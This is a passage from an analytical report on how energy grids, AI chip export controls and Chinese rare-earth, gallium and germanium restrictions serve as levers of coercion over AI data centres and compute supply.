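The attacks then intensified. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector between September and late November, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Another 40 or more followed in the first three days of December (Костенко, 2026, *За перші три дні зими Росія понад 40 разів цілеспрямовано била*). The power company DTEK said it had reconnected nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions during November, a total that probably includes many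 homes more than once.

The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects electricity shortages this winter in every scenario. In the mildest, with no serious new damage, demand exceeds supply for about 290 hours between November and March, by up to 2.57 GW. If the attacks worsen, demand exceeds supply for 2,464 hours, or 68 per cent of the time, by up to 5.67 GW. Three days at −20 °C would raise the peak shortfall to 6.67 GW (UA.NEWS's *Zimą Ukraina stanie w obliczu niedoboru energii elektrycznej niezależnie od scenariusza*).

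### Why the physical damage lasted

After the 2015 attack, engineers only had to switch working equipment back on, but after a missile strike they have to replace damaged equipment. Factories build large transformers and turbines to order, and the Green Deal Ukraine study names long delivery times as a main obstacle, along with a staff shortage of 25 to 30 per cent at critical sites.

Air-raid alerts also slow the work, because crews must leave the site each time. Ukraine's energy minister says Russia also strikes the repair crews (Vivdych 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). Russia can also hit a repaired site again. Kyiv's three combined heat and power plants, with about 1.3 GW between them, went through repairs after last winter, but in October the mayor said the city's generating capacity had been "destroyed". The head of DiXi Group presumed most of these plants were completely wrecked again,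 though the government does not publish the extent of the damage (Mediafax, *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*).

Protective structures help to a limited extent. By August, Ukraine had finished about 200 of the heavier ones around energy equipment, but IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) still ranks air defence as the best protection, ahead of concrete and spare parts.

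The World Bank and its partners estimate that rebuilding Ukraine's energy sector would cost nearly 91 billion dollars over ten years. The estimate includes modernisation and better protection, so it overstates the damage. But Ukraine would have to keep paying for years after a ceasefire.

### What Russia has got for it

The strikes meet the test for coercion because Russia named a condition. In November 2022 Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. The strikes are also an attempt to wear the country down whether or not it gives in. Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told ABC News that the objective was "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization".

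By early December 2026, after more than four years of attacks, Ukraine had not accepted Russia's terms. The closest it had come to a concession was President Zelenskyy's offer on 11 October to stop bombing Russian oil refineries if Moscow curbed its attacks on the grid. The offer was an exchange, and Ukraine had something to trade, since Zelenskyy says its strikes have disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity.

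Later the same day President Trump announced that both sides had agreed to an "energy ceasefire". Zelenskyy said he knew of no deal but would accept one if Moscow did (The National's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to 'energy ceasefire'* (2026)). Zelenskyy said Russia attacked energy sites 76 times in the following week. Ukraine says it held back at first and then resumed strikes. Trump had made a similar claim on 14 September, and no truce followed then either. The only pause that seems to have held lasted four days, from 29 January to 1 February, and the source is a partisan American site (RedState's *Trump Announces of Energy Ceasefire Between Russia and Ukraine* (2026)).

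Russia's attacks on the grid have so far weakened Ukraine's economy without changing its government's position. In a survey published in October, 62 per cent of companies in Ukraine named the reliability of electricity as one of the main risks to their business this winter. The same pressure may still have more influence on a final settlement.

### What a data centre does when the grid fails

Most factories can stop for an hour and start again, but a data centre that serves customers has to run without a break. Its servers shut down if they lose power for even a fraction of a second, so batteries carry the load for the few minutes until diesel generators take over. Operators commonly keep enough fuel on site for a day or two.

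The quantities are large. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 100 megawatts (MW) needs about 27,000 litres an hour, or 650,000 a day. Suppose it stores two days' supply, 1.3 million litres, and ten lorries a day each bring another 30,000. By the buffer formula,

T = 1,300,000 / (650,000 − 300,000) ≈ 3.7 days

Keeping the site running indefinitely would take about 22 lorries a day. A one-gigawatt site would need one every seven minutes, day and night.

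A blackout does less harm to a data centre that trains models than to one that answers users' requests. Training software regularly saves its progress, so an interrupted site loses the work done since the last save and the time it spends without power. When a site that answers requests goes down, users lose service immediately unless another data centre has room to take over.

The 2015 blackout would hardly have affected a data centre with these defences. But the data centre could not keep running through the winter that DiXi Group forecasts, in which the grid is short of power two hours out of three for five months. A government rationing electricity would probably also supply hospitals and water pumps before data centres.

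### Transformers

A large data centre takes power from the grid at high voltage and needs its own transformers to lower it. If one fails or a drone hits it, generators can supply power for a while, but a replacement may take years to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America now wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes as long as five, up from about one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each one to order, skilled workers are scarce, and the United States imports most of its large transformers.

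Data centre owners can guard against the loss of a transformer by buying a spare. By the Carnegie figures, a 100-megawatt AI site running at full capacity earns nearly 200 million dollars a month, or more than 6 million a day. A transformer for a site that size costs a few million dollars, so a spare would pay for itself if it saved about a day of lost business. But the spare has to match the voltage and design of the transformer it replaces, and if the two stand side by side, the same drones can hit both. Orders for spares also lengthen the queue for other buyers, including grid operators in Ukraine.

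### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter gas turbines or engines let an operator avoid waiting for a grid connection, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that they can get a site running a year or more sooner. xAI's Colossus data centre in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW of on-site generation in Ohio. A site with its own power station can also keep running when the grid goes down, if its equipment can work without the grid.

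On-site power usually costs more than grid power, though electricity prices have little effect on a data centre's returns. Part of the extra cost pays for spare turbines. Suppose a site needs 100 MW and buys 25 MW turbines that each work 95 per cent of the time. With four turbines, all four must be running, which happens 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of the time, so the site would be short of power for about 68 days a year. With six turbines, any four are enough and the shortfall drops to about 20 hours a year, but the owner has to buy 50 per cent more turbines.

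That calculation assumes that breakdowns are unrelated, but if one gas pipeline feeds the site, its failure stops all six turbines together. Sites can store diesel in tanks, but few can store a useful amount of gas. In February 2021, a severe winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and processing plants just as power stations needed more fuel. Power cuts then shut down some of the electrically driven equipment that kept the gas moving, which reduced the power stations' supply further. A data centre with its own turbines would have escaped the power cuts only if its gas had kept arriving.

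Turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028, and buyers of turbines of 50 MW or more wait two to three years or longer. An owner who loses a large turbine in an attack or accident joins the same queue as companies building new sites.

Developers interviewed for the Carnegie paper mostly see on-site gas as a temporary source of power until their sites are connected to the grid. On-site gas suits sites of a few hundred megawatts better than the largest planned ones, which will draw several gigawatts.

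### Northern Virginia, July 2024

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024 a protective device failed on a high-voltage line there. Automatic equipment switched the line off and on several times to clear the fault, and each attempt made the voltage in the area dip for a fraction of a second.

The data centres' batteries could cope with any one of these dips. But many sites were set to move their whole load to backup power after three dips within a minute, and to keep it there. About 60 data centres did this almost at once, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using, so frequency and voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring the voltage down. Staff then had to reconnect the data centres by hand, which took hours. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation,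 which sets standards for the grid, reviewed the event and traced the loss of demand to the customers' own equipment.

No customers lost power, and the data centres' backup systems worked perfectly. The event is worrying for the grid because those systems suddenly removed a large amount of demand. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of their largest power station, but they had much less reason to plan for losing a similar amount of demand, because ordinary customers don't all switch off in the same minute. Data centres with similar settings do, and the amount of demand that can disappear grows with every new site.

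### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Just after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An investigation by European grid operators found that the voltage had risen too high. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage up further and made more plants disconnect. About 15 GW of generation was lost within seconds. Spain's grid operator did not finish restoring the network until the early hours of the next morning. Spain's government found no evidence of a cyberattack.

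Data centres in both countries mostly kept running on their generators, but this did little for local users. Homes and offices had no power for their routers, and phone masts stopped working as their batteries ran down. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, recorded a fall in traffic of about 90 per cent from Portugal within hours and about 80 per cent from Spain. Customers abroad could still use a server in Madrid. A local bank or hospital can use a data centre during a blackout only if the network and its own building also keep working.

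The two events have a mechanism in common. When demand disappears, lightly loaded power lines tend to push the voltage up, and high voltage set off the collapse in Spain. If 1,500 MW of data centres had dropped off a grid in that condition, they would have made the voltage problem worse. Nobody has shown this happening, and the Virginia grid recovered easily. Still, a data centre can help bring down the grid it depends on, and changing its protection settings is cheaper than building more lines.

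### Who else could cut the power

In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases keeping access for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group's main aim was to prepare to disrupt services in a crisis or war, rather than to spy. China denies involvement. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a warning.

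If that account is right, the intrusions already act as a deterrent without cutting anyone's power. The Ukrainian record suggests that an attack through computers alone would black out an area for hours, which a data centre's generators can cover. An outage could last much longer if the attackers damaged transformers or turbines, which take a long time to replace. Attackers who hit many utilities at once could also leave too few crews to restore power by hand.

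A foreign supplier's government could stop the sale of parts. Many critical transformer components come from China, so Beijing could lengthen the wait for transformers, which already runs to years. The supplier could also interfere with equipment after installation. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Such devices could give someone hidden access, but their discovery does not show that anyone had used it.

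Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, raise the same concern about Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies are competing to build data centres. They find that entities linked to China could influence power grids and 147 power plants in the region. They argue that the US government should finance power stations along with data centres, because an American-run site is only partly secure if China can influence its grid. Their evidence is about who could cut the power, and they don't report a case in which anyone did. A Chinese company that cut power to a data centre would also black out the site's neighbours and damage its own business in the region.

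Governments and utilities have the most direct control over a data centre's grid power, and they use it openly. A 2025 Texas law requires users of 75 MW or more that connect after the end of that year to install equipment that lets their utility disconnect them during shortages severe enough to require power cuts. In an emergency, the state's grid operator can also order large sites with enough backup generation to switch to it or to use less power. These rules aim to protect other customers, and a data centre with working generators should lose little in an outage of a few hours. But in the 2021 winter storm, the Texas operator kept power cuts in force for about 70 hours. A site with two days of diesel would have run out before the cuts ended unless lorries could reach it on icy roads.

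Utilities can also refuse new customers. In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements to supply new data centres around Columbus because requests far exceeded what its lines could carry. The halt ended only after state regulators approved new terms in July 2025. For up to 12 years, large data centres there must now pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. That helps explain why developers there build so quickly, but the same officials could also lower those sites' priority.

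## United States export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and Washington has usually refused one. The first rules named nothing China could do to have them lifted, so they were a policy of denial rather than coercion. Washington later also used chips to bargain in trade talks and attached conditions to sales in the Gulf.

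### How American rules reach foreign factories

According to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, TSMC's factories in Taiwan make the AI chips of both Nvidia and its main rival in chip design, Google. Google rents out its chips instead of selling them. The US government's control over these factories rests largely on the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American software or technology.

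US export controls can apply to AI chips that foreign firms design and make abroad, even if the chips never enter the United States. For example, a factory in Taiwan may need a licence to make a chip designed by a Chinese company if the designers used American software or the factory uses American machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues these licences. A factory that ignored the rule could lose access to the tools it needs to make chips for its other customers.

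In May 2025 the department applied this reasoning to Huawei's Ascend, China's best-known AI chip. It judged that the chips had been made in breach of the controls and warned that anyone who bought, financed or used one could be breaking American law, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

The United States has less control over chipmaking machines because ASML is Dutch and other important suppliers are Japanese. In December 2024, it widened the rule to cover more equipment made abroad, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own export controls.

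### From denial to bargaining

The export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 and tightened in October 2023 were both measures of denial. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2022 controls aimed to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, run supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In 2023 the United States tightened the limits and extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to Chinese companies wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said the aim was to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its military.

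The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers and offered large numbers of chips to buyers that accepted security conditions. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

In 2025 the US ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet the 2023 limits, became a bargaining tool. In April the government began to require a licence for the chip, which stopped sales to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

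Washington made a similar exchange that autumn. On 29 September 2025 it extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on the list. It suspended that rule for a year after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

Using export controls as bargaining chips conflicts with using them to deny China a capability. When Washington trades a control away, China gains the capability the control was meant to deny and has a reason to retaliate against the next one.

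### The H200, which Beijing held back

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for licence applications with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Each buyer had to screen the customers who would use the chips remotely. The government collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

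Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a commercial aim. The sales also resemble Fishman's approach to deterrence, since Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia would have more to lose from a later cut-off. But the rule did not make the sales conditional on China's own conduct.

China did not take up most of the AI chips that the United States cleared for sale there. The United States had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). China admitted the first deliveries in August under its own import licences, but required each company to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally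 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese processors, so it restricted imports that would have given them more compute immediately. Offering to sell chips to a country cannot keep it dependent on them if its government is willing to accept the disadvantages of doing without them.

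### Chips for G42 and Humain

In the Gulf, the United States has used access to chips mainly to obtain promises. The 2023 rules required licences for sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, partly because officials feared that chips or computing power would reach China through those countries. In April 2024, Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

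In May 2025 Trump visited the Gulf, and the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

The first 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the planned campus's power, if they draw as much per chip as those at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. That site was running about 100,000 chips of the previous model on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The buyer needs further licences to fill the rest of the campus, so the United States keeps its leverage until the campus is finished.

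A host country gains leverage as more chips are installed in its data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could do real harm by threatening to take it offline, much as OPEC members can with oil. The Gulf states' share is still far smaller than that, and they would also lose income if they shut down their own data centres.

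### Why a chip cut-off works slowly

A ban leaves installed chips running, so its effect depends on how a country's stock of compute changes each year:

C₁ = C₀ − W + H + I

where C₀ is this year's stock, C₁ is next year's, W is the chips that operators retire, H is the chips made at home and I is imports, whether licensed or smuggled. An export ban directly reduces only I.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, has doubled its stock every year and keeps each chip for five years. About half of its chips are less than a year old. If it makes no chips and can no longer import any, it will still have about 77 units after three years, compared with 800 if its stock had kept doubling. It will have retired about 23 units and will not have added the more than 700 units it otherwise would have.

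Doubling is a plausible pace, since IAPS cites data showing that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled almost every year since 2019. Operators usually replace chips every three to six years, often because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so its operators can keep old chips running for longer.

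Services keep running when a ban takes effect, but over the following years developers train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers than they would have without it. People disagree about whether the controls work because nobody can observe what developers would otherwise have built.

### How much compute China has

The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that China's output of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of American output that year and will be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. American output here must include chips that TSMC makes for American designers.

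China's clusters amounted to nearly a fifth of America's, many times what its own factories could have supplied. Most of the difference must have come from chips bought before the controls, weaker chips that the rules allowed, and smuggling. If imports had stopped completely, China's total would gradually fall towards a few per cent of America's as older chips wore out.

These shares are based on where chips are located, so China's 14 per cent excludes capacity that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. They may also miss smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason to hide them.

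Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Tavenner equates that to the compute of one or two leading supercomputers. Nvidia has called the diversion found by authorities and journalists "a drop in the ocean" compared with what China already has. Even by the 450,000 estimate, smugglers brought in about half as many chips over two years as the US government licensed for Chinese buyers in a few months.

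Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling to China. The company says it complies with export law. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could also use advanced chips legally by renting them in a data centre outside China. The Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service its export rules didn't cover, because nothing was shipped to the user.

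Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centres anywhere in the world to have a licence to use advanced chips to give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre with that many chips draws only a megawatt or two. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

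The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American, because the US government sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. It exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, but its own rental limit is less than half the number of chips a buyer could have imported without a licence under the old rule's small-order exception.

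The new rule applies to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it starts using these chips to serve restricted customers above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Courts may not uphold all of this. The Commerce Department had earlier pressed Congress to pass a bill giving the department authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress never passed the bill.

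The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by 44 to 62 billion dollars next year. Nvidia expects no loss, because it has more orders than it can fill and can sell the chips to other customers. Both could be right about the chips, since the rule could block that many sales and Nvidia could still find other buyers. If Chinese companies had been renting chips on anything like the scale Jefferies implies, renting was a much larger gap in the controls than smuggling, and the rule closes it. Beijing has promised countermeasures without saying what they will be.

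### The case for and against

Supporters of the controls argue that chips are the one input to AI that China lacks. It has plenty of electricity, land and engineers. AI companies spend more on compute than on anything else, and IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on staff pay. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have also tended to score better on tests of reasoning and mathematics.

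Opponents of the controls say that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that Chinese developers will eventually combine efficient methods with advanced chips of their own. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had recently matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a model that cost about a tenth as much to train. IAPS replies that companies use such savings to train larger models, and that if having less compute were an advantage, governments wouldn't be competing to import chips.

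That reply is convincing about the present, but it doesn't address the longer-term worry that the controls shield Chinese chipmakers from competition at home. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument for years, and it also serves Nvidia's interest in selling to China. Beijing's handling of the H200 weakens the argument, since China protected its chipmakers even when Washington was willing to allow sales. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the controls, and has spent more than 150 billion dollars. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, but lifting them probably wouldn't end it.

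The evidence so far supports the controls on chipmaking equipment more clearly than those on chips. In the formula, chip bans limit I, which smugglers can partly restore, while equipment bans limit H, which is still tiny. The controls have kept China short of compute, but it still has advanced AI. How much the shortage matters depends on how China uses the compute it has.

Congress is close to tightening controls on both chips and chipmaking tools. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026 that party leaders had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict more chipmaking tools and require ASML and others to get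 American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier version would have banned that servicing outright.

### Tracking chips and switching them off

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require some way of detecting whether exported chips have been diverted to countries such as China. Inspections, sworn company statements or signals from the chips could all meet the requirement.

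One way to use signals to locate a chip is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Given the speed of light in fibre, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found signals to be the cheapest of the options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

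The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could meet them, though they never put it in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its tracking software. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia has named no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

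A different objection is that the bill is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out that the committee's March text allows "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring diverted chips back or hide the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

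Location checks would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips were where they were supposed to be. The bill also would not let anyone disable a chip found in China. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate. His party takes control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the stricter bill's chances.

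China has objected to remote control of AI chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or disable the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued that a built-in off switch would help hackers. Anyone who stole the means to use such a switch could also shut down American and allied data centres.

Requiring a valid licence to run AI chips would also increase the risk to buyers. Today a customer that loses favour with the US government can usually keep running its existing chips for years. With a licence requirement, refusing renewal could stop those chips as quickly as closing a cloud account. That would make the controls far more effective against smugglers, but it would also give every foreign buyer, including allies, a strong reason to look for chips that don't need a licence to run.

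## China's export controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium

The United States controls who can buy the best AI chips, but China refines most of the world's supply of several metals used in chipmaking machines and data centres. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of those metals, partly in response to American chip controls and tariffs. It had probably used such metals as leverage once before, in a dispute with Japan over a fishing boat.

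### The disputed halt of 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later Japanese companies began reporting that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Some shipments resumed within days, but delays continued into November.

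Beijing never acknowledged an embargo, and some analysts doubt that there was one. China had already cut its export quotas sharply in July, and monthly trade figures show no clear break in September. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, argue that monthly totals can hide a stoppage of a few weeks and lump cheap metals such as cerium together with far more valuable ones. In a Japanese government survey in late September, all 31 firms that dealt in rare earths reported obstacles to export. Traders said that even Chinese producers with plenty of quota left were holding back shipments. In 2012 the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, more or less conceded that China had halted shipments.

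That is strong evidence of a short, deliberate halt, but weaker evidence that the halt caused the price spike that followed. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) reports that dysprosium oxide rose from 91 dollars a kilogram in January 2009 to 2,377 in August 2011. That peak came some nine months after shipments had returned to normal, so the quotas probably explain more of the spike than the halt does.

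Japan released the captain four days after the halt began, which may have been what China wanted. China had also detained four Japanese nationals and broken off ministerial contacts, so nobody can say how much the rare earth halt contributed to his release. The drawbacks for China came later. The United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against its quotas at the World Trade Organization. Japan had bought 82 per cent of its rare earths directly from China in 2010, according to an op-ed in the Ifri-CIGS (2012) series, and it put 250 million dollars of public money into Lynas, an Australian mining company.

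### Why refining is the chokepoint

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the earth's crust but occur mixed together in ore. A company that wants one of them, such as dysprosium, has to mine them all and separate them, which can take hundreds of chemical stages, before turning each into pure metal.

China mined about 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, or 69 per cent. It carried out about 91 per cent of separation and metal production, and made around 94 per cent of the strongest type of permanent magnet. A country that opens its own mine therefore still depends on China unless it also builds refineries and magnet factories. Until 2025 the main American mine, Mountain Pass in California, sent ore to China.

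China is itself vulnerable in heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. It has depleted its own deposits and now relies largely on Myanmar. In late 2024 a rebel force, the Kachin Independence Army, captured the main mining area there and put a 20 per cent levy on exports. Shipments in March 2025 were 89 per cent lower than a year earlier, though they recovered quickly once the rebels and China began talks.

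Gallium production is even more concentrated. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Producers extract it mostly as a by-product of refining bauxite for aluminium. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan closed in the 2010s.

### Where the metals enter AI infrastructure

In lithography machines, motors with powerful rare-earth magnets position silicon wafers to within nanometres. Smaller rare-earth magnets move the reading arms of the hard disks that store much of the data in data centres. Gallium nitride goes into power supplies because transistors made of it waste less electricity as heat than silicon ones. Germanium in the core of optical fibre bends light back inwards so that the signal doesn't leak out. On long routes, short lengths of fibre treated with erbium, a rare earth, amplify the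 signal.

The quantities are small. If each hard disk contains 10 grams of magnets, a million disks need 10 tonnes, while China exported 62,585 tonnes of rare earths and rare-earth products in 2025. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Even at $1,850 a kilogram, the record price outside China in April 2026, a year's world supply would cost less than $1.9 billion.

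Materials with small markets are cheap to stockpile, but companies have little reason to build refineries for them. Gallium stocks outside China were already running down in 2024, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). Japan keeps government-backed reserves of high-risk materials, meant to cover months of disruption. The United States has announced a $12 billion reserve called Project Vault, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains*, an opinion piece.

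A cut-off would not stop a running data centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that solar panels and electric cars work for years after a country imports them, and the same is true of disks, power supplies and cables. As with a ban on chip sales, the harm would come later, when a shortage delayed new equipment and repairs.

### From licences to a rule on foreign-made goods

In August 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, just after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. It also banned exports of all dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users.

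In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, to any country. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and several manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Asia had to suspend production lines. China then granted licences, and by July its magnet exports to the United States had returned to their 2024 average.

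Exports of the raw materials for magnets did not recover in the same way. China's exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May 2025, and its exports of the seven controlled elements declined over the year, while its exports of finished magnets rose. Sanderson concludes that China kept exporting magnets but withheld from competitors the materials they would need to replace those magnets.

Beijing also learns from the licences who uses its metals and for what, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. German carmakers, for example, had to promise in a letter for each batch of magnets that they would not use them for military purposes.

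On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce announced controls on goods made outside China, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, and parts containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the item's value. A motor worth $5,000 would need a permit if it contained $5 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The rule also covered sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films onto wafers.

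The notice set special rules for advanced computing. MOFCOM would decide case by case on permits for items meant for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, which includes all leading AI chips, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. It would do the same for items meant for the equipment and materials used to make those chips, and for AI research with potential military uses. MOFCOM would normally refuse permits for military use. If China had enforced the rule, a Dutch or Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment might have needed Beijing's permission to send a replacement motor to a chip factory in Taiwan.

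### The truce and its two-month extensions

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. On 7 November China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so China never enforced them. China also suspended the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States until 27 November 2026, but the ban on sales to the American military remained, the law firm Pillsbury notes. The licensing rules of 2023 and April 2025 also stayed in force.

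China extended both suspensions shortly before they expired, each by only two months. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Those controls include licence requirements for five more rare earths, among them erbium, which is used in fibre amplifiers (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January.

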